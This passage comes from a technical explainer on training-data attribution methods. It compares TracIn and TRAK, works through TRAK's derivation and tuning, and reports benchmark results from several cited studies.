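The average $m_t$ is a form of momentum that spreads an example's effect over later steps. With the usual $\beta_1=0.9$, the current batch gets a weight of one tenth in $m_t$, and the rest comes from earlier batches. Even TracInIdeal then misattributes the loss change at a step, because most of it is due to examples from those earlier batches.

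Adam's division by $\sqrt{v_t}$ causes another error. Suppose one weight typically has gradients of about 1 and another of about 0.01. Adam moves both weights by similar amounts, so moving the first changes the test loss about 100 times as much as moving the second, but a plain dot product of the training and test gradients counts the first about 10,000 times as much.

Garima and colleagues noted that other optimisers would need a different derivation, but expected TracInCP to keep its form. Later work suggests that this was too optimistic. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with AdamW, removed examples from single steps and repeated the rest of the run. They compared the true effects with two estimates, one that assumes SGD and one that follows AdamW's actual updates. Both estimates include the product over later steps that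 TracIn omits. The table gives each estimate's rank correlation with the true effects at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small image network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
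| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW formula did better throughout, and for GPT-2 it nearly doubled the correlation. But its estimates were still poor for runs with high learning rates, where the first-order approximation fails. The approximation's errors build up as training continues, so estimates are most accurate for examples used shortly before the end. Deng and colleagues didn't test TracIn itself, which makes the same assumption about SGD and also leaves out the later steps.

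Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, reach a similar conclusion for In-Run Data Shapley. They estimated Shapley values by retraining on random subsets, once with SGD and once with Adam, and found a correlation of 0.058 between the two sets. Part of that disagreement is probably noise, since Shapley values from retraining are unstable even for a single optimiser. Their adapted method replaces the training gradient with Adam's update direction and treats Adam's running averages as fixed within each step. Its scores had a correlation above 0.99 with the true changes in loss, compared with 0.74 for the SGD version. Those changes are also defined step by step, so the 0.99 correlation doesn't mean that the method can predict the outcome of retraining.

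The practical effect of this mismatch is less clear. When Ding and colleagues searched for the training passage behind a paraphrase, the right passage had an average rank of 6.6 with the Adam version and 150 with the SGD version. But in the original GPT-2 experiments, which also used the SGD formula in place of the Adam one, the right passage ranked first.

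## TRAK: treating a trained network as a linear model

TracIn compares gradients directly, so it ignores how the other training examples would compensate for a missing one. Influence functions account for this through the inverse Hessian, but deep networks break the assumptions behind them. TRAK applies the same correction to a simpler model. In 1981 the statistician Daryl Pregibon published a quick and accurate estimate of how a logistic regression changes when it loses one training example. Park and colleagues replace the neural network with a logistic regression that approximates it near its final weights, then apply Pregibon's estimate to that.

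TRAK approximates the network's output with a linear function of the weights, shortens the gradients with a random projection, applies Pregibon's formula, averages the results over several networks, and sets small scores to zero.

### Turning the network into a logistic regression

For a classifier, TRAK's model output function is the log-odds of the correct class,

$$f(z;\theta)=\log\frac{p(z;\theta)}{1-p(z;\theta)},$$

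where $p(z;\theta)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of $z$. The log-odds is 0 when this probability is 0.5 and about 4.6 when it is 0.99, and it has no upper limit.

Ordinary logistic regression handles two classes, while a network may have a thousand. One could break the problem into comparisons between pairs of classes, but that takes on the order of $c^2$ comparisons for $c$ classes, or a million for ImageNet. The log-odds makes this unnecessary. Solving the definition for $p$ gives $p=1/(1+e^{-f})$, so the usual classification loss becomes

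$$L=-\log p=\log\left(1+e^{-f}\right),$$

which is exactly the loss of a logistic regression with two classes, "right label" and "any other label", in which the answer is always "right label". For example, suppose a network gives a cat picture probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for frog. The log-odds is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. The loss is −log 0.7 = 0.357, and log(1 + e^(−0.847)) gives the same number. How the remaining 0.3 divides between dog and frog affects neither.

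The first step of TRAK then replaces $f$ with a straight-line approximation around the final weights $\theta^\star$:

$$\hat f(z;\theta)=f(z;\theta^\star)+g(z)\cdot(\theta-\theta^\star),\qquad g(z)=\nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^\star).$$

Note that $g(z)$ is now the gradient of the log-odds, whereas TracIn uses the gradient of the loss. The approximation is still a complicated function of the image, but it is linear in the weights. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of training example $i$, and collect everything that doesn't depend on $\theta$ into a constant $b_i$. The training loss becomes

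$$\sum_i\log\left(1+\exp\left(-(g_i\cdot\theta+b_i)\right)\right),$$

a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients instead of pixels.

TRAK linearises the network's log-odds but keeps the exact curve from log-odds to loss, because a straight line fits the loss badly. Raising the log-odds from 3 to 6 only lowers the loss from 0.049 to 0.002, while raising it from −6 to −3 lowers the loss from 6.00 to 3.05. The same approach works for any loss that is convex in the chosen output. For CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, Park and colleagues add two log-odds, one for finding the right caption and one for finding the right image. For a language model that fills in hidden words, they add up the log-odds of the hidden tokens.

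This step draws on the theory of the neural tangent kernel, the function that takes two examples and returns the dot product $g(z)\cdot g(z')$. In an extremely wide network, the gradients hardly change during training, so the network behaves like a linear model with gradients as inputs, and the kernel determines what it learns. In ordinary networks the gradients do change, especially early on. TRAK, short for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel, uses the "after kernel", which is the kernel at the end of training. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this models only the later stage of training, when the network's features have roughly settled. TRAK may therefore miss the effect of an example that mattered mainly because it helped form those features.

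### Random projection

The new logistic regression has one input for every weight in the network, which is far too many. The second step shortens the gradients by random projection, as Garima and colleagues did for TracInCP, using a matrix $P$ with $D$ rows and $k$ columns, where $D$ is the number of weights and $k$ is much smaller:

$$\phi(z)=P^\top g(z).$$

If the entries of $P$ have mean 0 and variance $1/k$, the error in the dot product of two perpendicular gradients of length 1 is typically about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.016 for $k$ = 4,000. (TRAK uses entries with variance 1, but the scale cancels in the next step.)

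Keeping the dot products is enough to preserve how the linear model trains. With a very small learning rate, the log-odds on a test example $z$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{df(z)}{dt}=\sum_i(1-p_i)\,g_i\cdot g(z),$$

where $p_i$ is the current probability of the correct label for training example $i$. The gradients enter only through their dot products. Each term in this sum is also the credit that TracIn would give example $i$ at that moment, if one measured the log-odds on the test example instead of the loss.

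For a model with 300 million weights and $k$ = 1,024, the matrix would take up more than a terabyte, so the TRAK software generates its entries as needed instead of storing them.

### The one-step Newton formula

In the third step, TRAK estimates what happens to the projected logistic regression without example $i$. At the best weights, the gradients of all the training losses add up to zero. The gradient of the loss on example $i$ is $-(1-p_i)\phi_i$, so without that example the rest add up to $(1-p_i)\phi_i$. Newton's method moves towards a minimum by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the curvature. One such step gives

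$$\theta_{\setminus i}\approx\theta^\star-H_{\setminus i}^{-1}\phi_i(1-p_i),\qquad H=\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,\phi_j\phi_j^\top,$$

where $H_{\setminus i}$ is the same sum as $H$ without the term for $i$. Inverting a different matrix for every example would take too long, but a standard identity expresses all these inverses through the inverse of $H$. The estimated fall in the test example's log-odds is then

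$$f(z;\theta^\star)-f(z;\theta_{\setminus i})\approx\frac{\phi(z)^\top H^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)}{1-p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i^\top H^{-1}\phi_i}.$$

The denominator accounts for the curvature lost when the example is removed, which influence functions leave out. In the earlier example with the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, influence functions predicted a shift of −1.2 after removing the 10. The denominator there is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, and dividing −1.2 by 0.8 gives the exact shift, −1.5.

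Park and colleagues found that neither the denominator nor the factors $p_j(1-p_j)$ in $H$ improved the scores, so they dropped both. TRAK's score for a single network is

$$\tau(z)_i=\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the projected training gradients. A positive score means that the example raised the probability of the correct label.

One can reach nearly the same formula from influence functions. The Hessian of the loss on one example in the original network is

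$$\nabla^2L=p(1-p)\,gg^\top-(1-p)\nabla^2f.$$

The Gauss-Newton approximation keeps the first term and drops the second, which contains the network's second derivatives. The first terms, summed over the training set, give $H$ (before projection), and the loss gradient of example $i$ is $-(1-p_i)g_i$. Substituting $H$ and this gradient into the influence function gives the numerator of the Newton formula. So linearising the network and using the Gauss-Newton matrix amount to the same approximation.

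TRAK departs from this by dropping the factors $p_j(1-p_j)$. With these factors, an example with probability 0.99 contributes a twenty-fifth as much to $H$ as an example with probability 0.5 and a gradient of the same length. By the end of training, most examples have probabilities near 1, which makes $H$ close to zero and its inverse unstable. The simpler matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ avoids this instability, which may be why it works better.

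### What the inverse matrix does

Suppose the projected training gradients are (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the test gradient is (1, 1). Then

$$\Phi^\top\Phi=\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1/8&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Training gradient | Plain dot product | With the inverse | Probability of correct label | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
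| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 |

The plain dot product gives each of the first two examples twice the score of the third. The inverse reverses the ranking because the first two examples both determine the first weight, so removing one leaves that weight near its old value. Only the third example determines the second weight. With 100 copies of (2, 0) instead of two, each copy would get 2/400 = 0.005. The copies' scores add up to 0.5 however many there are. Leave-one-out influence would give each copy close to zero, and TracIn would give each one the full dot product.

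The factor $1-p_i$ measures how strongly each example still affects the weights. The third example already has a probability of 0.95, so its factor is only 0.05 and it ranks below the two copies.

The full Newton formula can't be used on this small dataset because its denominator is zero for the third training example. Without that example, the data don't determine the second weight. This is rare when a dataset has many more examples than projected dimensions, because the quantity subtracted from 1 in the denominator averages $k/n$ over the $n$ training examples.

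### Averaging and thresholding

The fourth step repeats the calculation for $M$ networks, each with its own random seed, its own projection and its own random half of the training data. TRAK averages the two parts of the score separately and then multiplies them:

$$\left(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\phi_m(z)^\top(\Phi_m^\top\Phi_m)^{-1}\phi_{m,i}\right)\left(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M(1-p_{m,i})\right).$$

Park and colleagues use random halves mainly because of duplicates. If a picture has an exact duplicate, about a quarter of the networks train on the picture without the duplicate, and in those networks it has an effect of its own. The published algorithm applies this idea only partly, because it puts the gradients of all $n$ examples into $\Phi_m$, including those that network $m$ never trained on. The two copies therefore still share credit in the inverse. The algorithm also scores the examples that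 the network never saw. Strictly speaking, the Newton formula doesn't apply to them, but including them improved the results marginally.

The last step is soft-thresholding, which moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount $s$, stopping at zero. With $s$ = 0.06, the scores 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05 become 0.04, 0.04 and 0. The motivation comes from datamodels, which suggest that a prediction usually depends on few training examples. Soft-thresholding helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on tasks with two classes. For ImageNet, Park and colleagues kept 1,000 non-zero scores per test image, since a class has about 1,300 training images.

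### How much accuracy each step loses

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses the errors from linearising, projecting and taking a single Newton step. It compares TRAK's scores with leave-one-out influence on the model's output, which the paper calls the true influence.

The theory assumes that the training data come from a model of the same form as the one being trained, with a true weight vector of length $B$. It also assumes that extreme inputs are rare and that the linearised problem has a single minimum. The loss must curve upwards as a function of the model's output, and near the optimum the average loss must curve upwards by a similar amount in every direction. The main theorems also require fewer weights than training examples. Linear models and networks with one hidden layer can satisfy the conditions on the model.

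Tong and colleagues consider two extreme cases, one where the test example is the training example itself and one where it is independent of the training data. The table shows how the sizes grow or shrink, leaving out logarithmic factors and very small powers of $n$.

| Quantity | Same example | Independent example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True influence | $B^2/n$ | $B/n$ |
| Error from linearising | $B^2/n$ | $B/n$ |
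| Error from the Newton step | at most $B^2/n^{1.5}$ | at most $B/n^{1.5}$ |
| Score after projection | $(B^2/n)\cdot(k/D)$ | $(B/n)\cdot\sqrt{k/D}$ |

The error from the Newton step becomes negligible as the dataset grows, but the error from linearising remains as large as the influence itself. Two examples with similar true influence can therefore easily swap places in the ranking. For independent examples, both the influence and the error are smaller by a factor of $B$. In large problems $B$ is large, so a highly influential example still scores far above an irrelevant one. For cases in between, the influence and the errors shrink roughly in proportion to the correlation between the examples.

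Projection narrows this gap. In a simplified picture, projecting a gradient just keeps $k$ of its $D$ coordinates. The dot product of a gradient with itself is a sum of squares, all positive, so keeping a quarter of the terms leaves about a quarter of the total. The dot product of two unrelated gradients is a sum of positive and negative terms that mostly cancel. Its typical size grows with the square root of the number of terms, so keeping a quarter of them leaves about half. The ratio of strong influences to chance ones therefore halves. In general, it falls from about $B$ to $B\sqrt{k/D}$, and TRAK can distinguish the two only if $k$ is much larger than $D/B^2$.

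Tong and colleagues simulated this using a three-class problem with 100 input features and 200 weights. They measured the gap by dividing the 5th percentile of the strong influences by the 95th percentile of the independent ones. A ratio above 1 means the two groups hardly overlap.

| Scores | Gap |
| --- | --- |
| True influence | 1.66 |
| After linearising | 1.49 |
| After the Newton step | 1.49 |
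| Projected to 150 dimensions | 1.42 |
| Projected to 100 dimensions | 1.11 |
| Projected to 50 dimensions | 0.89 |
| Projected to 20 dimensions | 0.42 |

Linearising made the strong influences 1.6 to 1.8 times too large but barely reduced the gap. Most of the reduction came from projection. In this simulation $B^2$ is 100, so $D/B^2$ is only 2. Even a $k$ ten times as large left the groups heavily mixed, so the condition that $k$ be "much larger" has to be taken literally.

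They also tested a linear classifier on real images, using 200 random features of each CIFAR-10 picture. The classifier had 1,800 weights and labelled only 38.7% of the test images correctly. For each of 100 test images, they ranked 100 training images by true influence and by each approximation, starting with the image whose removal would most raise the log-odds of the correct label. The linearised scores ranked the right image first in 74 cases. Projecting to 1,350, 900 and 450 dimensions reduced this to 68, 44 and 26 respectively. On average, the top ten by linearised score included 77% of the true top ten, compared with 34% for the scores with 450 dimensions and 10% for guessing. The linearised scores matched the exact order of the true top five for six test images, and the projected scores did so for none.

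The main theorems do not cover large networks, because these usually have more weights than training examples and so have no single best set of weights to compare with. For example, the mT5-small language model that Park and colleagues used has 300 million weights, and they trained it on about 1.56 million texts. Tong and colleagues sketch an extension that penalises large weights, which gives the same dependence on $k/D$ if similar conditions on curvature and randomness hold. They leave a full treatment to future work.

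If the condition on $k$ carried over, the 4,000 dimensions used for mT5-small would require $B^2$ to be far above 75,000, and nobody knows the right value of $B$ for a real network. Averaging finished scores over $M$ models would relax the condition from $k$ to $Mk$. TRAK instead averages the two parts separately, which adds a bias that more models don't remove, although strong and weak influences remain separated. The theory also assumes that training always finds the single best set of weights, so it doesn't account for differences between random seeds.

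### Choosing the projection dimension

In experiments on cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues found that the LDS rose with $k$ at first and then fell, even though a larger $k$ preserves dot products better. They suggested that a small $k$ acts as a kind of regularisation, which stops the formula from fitting noise.

The formula also stops being useful when $k$ is too large. When $k$ equals the number of training examples, $\Phi$ is square, and if it is invertible, $\Phi(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top$ is the identity matrix, so each training example influences only itself. For slightly smaller $k$, $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$ greatly magnifies directions in which the training gradients hardly vary. For larger $k$, $\Phi^\top\Phi$ has no inverse.

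The usual remedy is to add a ridge term, replacing $\Phi^\top\Phi$ with $\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda I$, which is the same idea as damping in influence functions. In the example with three gradients, $\lambda$ = 1 changes the scores before weighting from 0.25, 0.25 and 1 to 0.22, 0.22 and 0.5. With $\lambda$ = 10 they are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.09, the same order as the plain dot products. A small ridge keeps the correction for shared directions, while a large one turns TRAK into something like TracIn with a single checkpoint.

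In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) disagree with Park and colleagues' argument that TRAK needs no ridge beyond the effect of the projection. They varied $k$ and $\lambda$ together and found that TRAK did poorly at high dimensions such as 8,192 only when the ridge was too small. With a well-chosen ridge, a higher dimension gave a better LDS. This explains the earlier fall, and it means the two settings can't be tuned separately.

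*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains when random projection preserves the scores. Computing the scores involves inverting a matrix, so the standard argument for projection, that it preserves dot products, doesn't guarantee that the scores will be accurate. Without a ridge, projection preserves the scores only if $k$ is at least the rank of the unprojected matrix, which for a large network is typically about the number of training examples. If $k$ is smaller, there can be no general guarantee that the scores are even roughly right. The original TRAK experiments all used a smaller $k$, with 20,000 for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for the 1.28 million of ImageNet.

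TRAK can give good results at these settings without reproducing the unprojected scores, because little is lost by not matching them. For a network with more weights than training examples, unprojected scores computed without a ridge usually have the same defect as scores at $k=n$, in that each training example influences only itself. The small $k$ probably helps by regularizing the scores, partly as a ridge would.

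With a ridge, the requirement on $k$ depends on the effective dimension,

$$d_\lambda=\sum_j\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\lambda},$$

where the $\mu_j$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix, which measure its size in different directions. A direction with $\mu_j$ far above $\lambda$ counts as almost 1, and one far below it counts as almost 0. In the small example with eigenvalues 8 and 1, $\lambda$ = 1 gives 8/9 + 1/2 = 1.39. Real networks have a few large eigenvalues and many tiny ones, so $d_\lambda$ can be far smaller than the number of examples. In tests with 5,000 training images, Hu and colleagues found that 10 to 100 times $d_\lambda$ was enough. A test example adds one more source of error, because part of its gradient may lie outside the directions that the training gradients span. This part should have no effect on the scores, but projection mixes some of it in. The error shrinks in proportion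 to $1/\sqrt{k}$.

A very large ridge $\lambda$ makes projection almost harmless but removes most of the correction the inverse provides. The best LDS came at intermediate values of $\lambda$. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend first choosing $\lambda$ by the LDS on a small validation set, using a large $k$, and then setting $k$ according to $d_\lambda$.

### Tuning without retraining

Measuring the LDS means retraining the model many times, which is what TRAK is supposed to avoid. Wang and colleagues propose a way to choose $\lambda$ from the gradients of the trained model alone. For each test example they compute

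$$\xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1t_3}},\qquad t_r=g^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-r}Fg,$$

where $g$ is the test gradient and $F$ is the empirical Fisher matrix, the average of $\nabla L\,\nabla L^\top$ over the training examples. They then pick the $\lambda$ for which the average of $\xi$ over a set of test examples is closest to 0.5.

The inverse multiplies each direction by a factor $1/(\mu_j+\lambda)$. The ratio $\xi$ is a weighted mean of these factors divided by their root mean square. It is 1 if all directions get the same factor, which is nearly the case with a very large ridge. It is close to 0 if a few flat directions get very large factors and dominate the scores. A value of 0.5 is a compromise between no correction and an unstable correction.

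The value 0.5 comes from experiments, not a proof. Wang and colleagues prove that a measure closely related to the LDS keeps improving as $\lambda$ increases, as long as $\xi$ is below a certain threshold, but computing that threshold requires retraining. Values of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well as 0.5, since $\xi$ changes quickly in that range. They tested the rule in six settings, from logistic regression on handwritten digits to a network that models piano music. It generally did much better than no ridge and often came close to the best possible $\lambda$, including for TRAK, although the theory covers only influence functions with the Fisher matrix. Setting $\lambda$ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues was less dependable, and no single quantile worked well in every setting. The models were small, and the LDS was the only measure of success.

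Many users still take their settings from earlier papers. *GUDA* (2026), a study of attribution for diffusion models, applied TRAK with 32,768 dimensions and $\lambda$ = 100, and also tried values of $\lambda$ ten times smaller and larger. Copying a value of $\lambda$ is risky because its effect depends on the size of the eigenvalues, which varies with the implementation. With TRAK's unscaled random matrix, the eigenvalues grow roughly in proportion to $k$, and they also depend on whether the software sums or averages the gradient products.

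Adding a ridge term $\lambda$ doesn't always help, either. *ARIA* (2026), which tests attribution methods on music, reports TRAK results for rhythm, harmony and timbre at three stages of a model. Positive values are good. With 2,048 dimensions and no ridge, the result for harmony at the finest stage was −5.52, and any $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 100 raised it to about +1.3. But for timbre at the middle stage, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 lowered the result from −3.67 to −9.98.

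## TracIn and TRAK on the same tests

Park and colleagues compared TRAK with TracIn and several other methods, mainly by their LDS. For each dataset, they used 100 random halves of the training set and 2,000 test examples, and averaged the log-odds over five models trained on each half.

Park and colleagues used four tasks. They trained ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-2, which contains only the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they used the larger ResNet-18. For QNLI, a language task in which a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, they fine-tuned BERT on 50,000 examples. They ran TracIn in its checkpoint form, TracInCP, and shortened its gradients to between 500 and 1,000 numbers.

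The table gives each LDS with its 95% margin of error and the number of training runs used to compute the scores. The times include training and are for one graphics processor.

| Dataset | TRAK LDS | TRAK models | TRAK minutes | TracIn LDS | TracIn models | TracIn minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-2 | 0.203 ± 0.003 | 5 | 3 | 0.056 ± 0.002 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 ± 0.004 | 20 | 20 | 0.056 ± 0.007 | 20 | 60 |
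| QNLI | 0.416 ± 0.010 | 10 | 640 | 0.077 ± 0.029 | 1 | 284 |
| ImageNet | 0.188 ± 0.006 | 100 | 2,920 | 0.008 ± 0.006 | 1 | 76 |

TRAK did better on all four tasks, but the two methods used the same number of models only on CIFAR-10. There TRAK scored almost five times as high. It also took a third of the time, because TracIn needs gradients from several checkpoints of each run. TracIn had the advantage on CIFAR-2, with 100 models to TRAK's five. On QNLI and ImageNet, TracIn had only one model, while TRAK had 10 and 100 respectively. Park and colleagues report that averaging over runs improved TracIn, so the QNLI and ImageNet results probably overstate the gap. Using more checkpoints from each run made little difference.

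The other gradient-based methods also did poorly. Influence functions scored 0.037 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 0.114 on QNLI. The version of TracIn that uses cosines instead of plain dot products was generally indistinguishable from the original. Datamodels, which fit a regression to retrained networks, scored 0.199 on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 models. They can score higher than TRAK, but only with far more training.

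In a second comparison, Park and colleagues compared each method's scores directly with datamodel coefficients instead of using the LDS. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they took the training images with non-zero coefficients and measured the rank correlation between the coefficients and the method's scores. The average correlation was 0.26 for TRAK with 100 models, 0.19 for TRAK with 20, 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn. Random scores gave −0.03.

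None of the LDS values in the table is close to 1, and part of the reason is noise in the retrained models. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out how much this noise matters. Let $\lambda$ be the variance that comes from the random seed divided by the variance that comes from the choice of training subset. If the test averages over $R$ models per subset, then the measured correlation is

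$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

The formula is for ordinary correlation but also holds approximately for rank correlation. Using the same kind of network and training set-up as Park and colleagues, they found a median $\lambda$ of 3.43 on CIFAR-10. With five models per subset, even a perfect method would score only about 0.77. Correcting for this raises TRAK's 0.271 to about 0.35 and TracIn's 0.056 to about 0.07. On QNLI, $\lambda$ was only 0.19, so the correction is about 2%. The noise lowers both methods' scores in the same proportion, so it can't explain the gap between them.

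### What the inverse matrix contributes

Park and colleagues also changed one part of TRAK's formula at a time and measured the LDS on CIFAR-2, with gradients projected to 2,000 dimensions.

| Version of TRAK | LDS |
| --- | --- |
| Standard formula | 0.499 |
| Newton denominator added | 0.499 |
| Factors $p_j(1-p_j)$ added to the matrix | 0.403 |
| Both added | 0.430 |
| Finished scores averaged, instead of each part separately | 0.416 |
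| Factor $1-p_i$ removed | 0.391 |
| Inverse matrix removed | 0.056 |

Pregibon's full formula, which is the version with both additions, does worse than the simplified one. TRAK's final form therefore comes partly from trial and error and partly from the derivation. Leaving out $1-p_i$ lowers the LDS by about a fifth, and removing the inverse matrix lowers it by almost nine tenths.

What remains without the inverse is nearly TracIn. The gradient of the loss is $-(1-p)$ times the gradient $g$ of the log-odds, so TracIn's score at one checkpoint is

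$$\eta\,(1-p)(1-p_i)\;g(z)\cdot g_i.$$

For a given test example, $\eta$ and $1-p$ are the same for every training example, so they don't affect the ranking. The rest, $(1-p_i)\,g(z)\cdot g_i$, is TRAK's score without the inverse or the projection. TracIn and TRAK without the inverse can still rank examples differently when scores are averaged over several runs, because TracIn gives more weight to runs that fit the test example badly. But on CIFAR-2 both had an LDS of 0.056.

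This also rules out some other explanations for TracIn's low score. The LDS used log-odds, while TracIn estimates changes in the loss. But in any one network, the loss falls exactly when the log-odds rise, so both give the same ranking. TracIn's gradients were also shortened to fewer dimensions than TRAK's, which adds error to the dot products, but TRAK without the inverse did no better with 2,000 dimensions.

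A small example shows how a plain dot product can fail the LDS test completely. Suppose there are ten training examples, all fitted equally well. Eight have the gradient (1, 0), two have (0, 1), and the test gradient is (1, 1). Every dot product is 1, so every half of the training set gets a predicted output of 5, and the scores can't rank the halves at all. With the inverse matrix, the eight similar examples get 1/8 each and the other two get 1/2 each. A half that contains $j$ of those two has a predicted output of

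$$\frac{5-j}{8}+\frac{j}{2}=0.625+0.375j.$$

This is the right order. Every half contains at least three of the eight similar examples, which is enough to learn the first weight, but a model trained on a half with neither of the other two examples can't learn the second weight.

Averaging over more training runs would not fix this. It reduces errors that vary from run to run, but the surplus of examples in one direction comes from the data and is present in every run. The CIFAR-2 results fit this explanation. With 100 runs each, TracIn scored 0.056 and TRAK scored 0.516. TRAK scored 0.096 even with a single model. The two methods had equal numbers of models only on CIFAR-2 and CIFAR-10, and the results without the inverse are for CIFAR-2 alone.

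The choice of layers matters as well. Park and colleagues replaced the full gradients with the features from the network's second-to-last layer, which amounts to using only the last layer's gradients. With 100 models, the LDS fell from 0.516 to 0.198 on CIFAR-2, from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.589 to 0.195 on QNLI. Yeh and colleagues had also found that the last layer works poorly for TracIn on text. Still, last-layer TRAK did better on CIFAR-2 than TracIn with gradients from the whole network, which suggests that the inverse matters more than the choice of layers.

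### Removing the top-ranked examples

Someone who wants to know what caused a particular prediction may care more about the few top-ranked examples than about random halves of the data. Removal tests check those examples directly and keep nearly all the training data. That matters for TRAK because its models train on random halves, as in the LDS, so the LDS could make TRAK look better than it would on a full training set.

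Park and colleagues ran one such test on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, which they trained on captioned photographs from MS COCO. CLIP turns the image and the caption into two vectors, which should have a high cosine similarity if the pair matches. The researchers chose 100 random image-caption pairs from outside the training set. For each pair, they removed the training examples with the highest scores, retrained the model from scratch ten times, and measured how far the pair's similarity fell.

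Removing the 400 examples that TRAK ranked highest, less than 0.5% of the training set, lowered image-caption similarity by an average of 0.36 times the gap between the dataset's 5th and 95th percentiles. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours, the training pairs that CLIP represents most similarly, lowered it by 0.11 on the same scale. Removing TracIn's top 400 had no significant effect.

The examples with the highest TRAK scores sometimes differed from those that looked most similar. For one image-caption pair, the nearest neighbour showed a polar bear, and TRAK gave it a negative score. In another pair, the image showed giraffes but the caption didn't mention them. The nearest neighbours all showed giraffes, whereas the examples with the highest TRAK scores had captions containing "a couple of animals", often with other animals in the picture. This is plausible because the model had to learn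 to match that caption, and pictures of giraffes with other captions wouldn't necessarily help.

The CLIP result is strong evidence against TracIn in this setting because it doesn't depend on the LDS or on adding up scores over half the dataset. However, CLIP was trained with Adam, and TracIn's formula assumes plain SGD. A version of TracIn adapted to Adam might have done better, but Park and colleagues didn't test one.

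They also repeated the test in which Ilyas and colleagues looked for the smallest set of training images whose removal makes a network misclassify a given CIFAR-10 image. TRAK with 100 models did about as well as datamodels fitted to 50,000 models. TracIn had done much worse than datamodels in the original test.

### Finding the source of a fact

The experiment that best shows what the tests measure used the mT5-small language model and FTRACE-TREX, a fact-retrieval benchmark that Akyurek and colleagues published in 2022. The benchmark contains short encyclopedia passages annotated with the facts each one states. In training, the model has to fill in a hidden part of a passage. The benchmark identifies facts that the model gets wrong before this training and right afterwards.

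For each fact, an attribution method ranks all the passages that state it together with 300 that don't. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first correct passage, averaged over facts. If the first correct passages for three facts are in positions 1, 2 and 10, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53.

TRAK, averaged over ten models, scored 0.42 and TracIn scored 0.09. BM25, a standard text search that ranks passages by the words they share with the question without using the model, scored 0.77, much higher than either gradient-based method.

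Park and colleagues then tested whether the model depended on the passages each method found. They took 50 facts that the model had learned and made three reduced training sets from about 1.56 million passages. They removed the 500 passages that TRAK ranked highest for each fact from the first set, the 500 that text search ranked highest for each fact from the second, and every passage annotated as stating one of the facts from the third. They fine-tuned the model again on each reduced set and averaged the results over eight models.

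| Choice of passages | Mean reciprocal rank | Passages removed | Fall in accuracy after removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRAK | 0.42 | 17,914 | 34% |
| Text search | 0.77 | 18,146 | 10% |
| Annotated sources | – | 10,780 | 12% |

The ranking of TRAK and text search reverses. Even with every annotated source removed, the model got most of the facts right, so it must have learned them from something else. Park and colleagues suggest that the annotations may have missed some sources. They also suggest that the model may combine facts, for instance by learning from one passage that the largest pyramid is in Giza and from another that Giza is in Egypt. It may also learn patterns of language, so that a passage stating that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help it work out that a person from Korea is Korean.

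But part of each fall in the removal experiment may come from retraining rather than from the missing passages. Park and colleagues chose the 50 facts because the model had answered them correctly after the original fine-tuning, and they measured the falls from 100%. A newly fine-tuned model would probably get some of them wrong even with all the data. Retraining affects all three rows, so it can't easily explain why TRAK's choices had an effect more than 20 percentage points larger. The annotated set was also smaller than the other two, but text search removed slightly more passages than TRAK and had the smallest effect.

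Retrieval and removal therefore measure different things. Text search is better at finding a passage to cite in support of a model's statement, and it requires no gradients. Finding which data made the model produce the statement requires a method that depends on the model, and the retrieval score can be misleading for that purpose. TracIn's retrieval score of 0.09 shows that it rarely finds passages stating the fact. But TracIn was not part of the removal experiment, so the results don't show whether the model relied on the passages it did find.

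### A comparison by TRAK's authors

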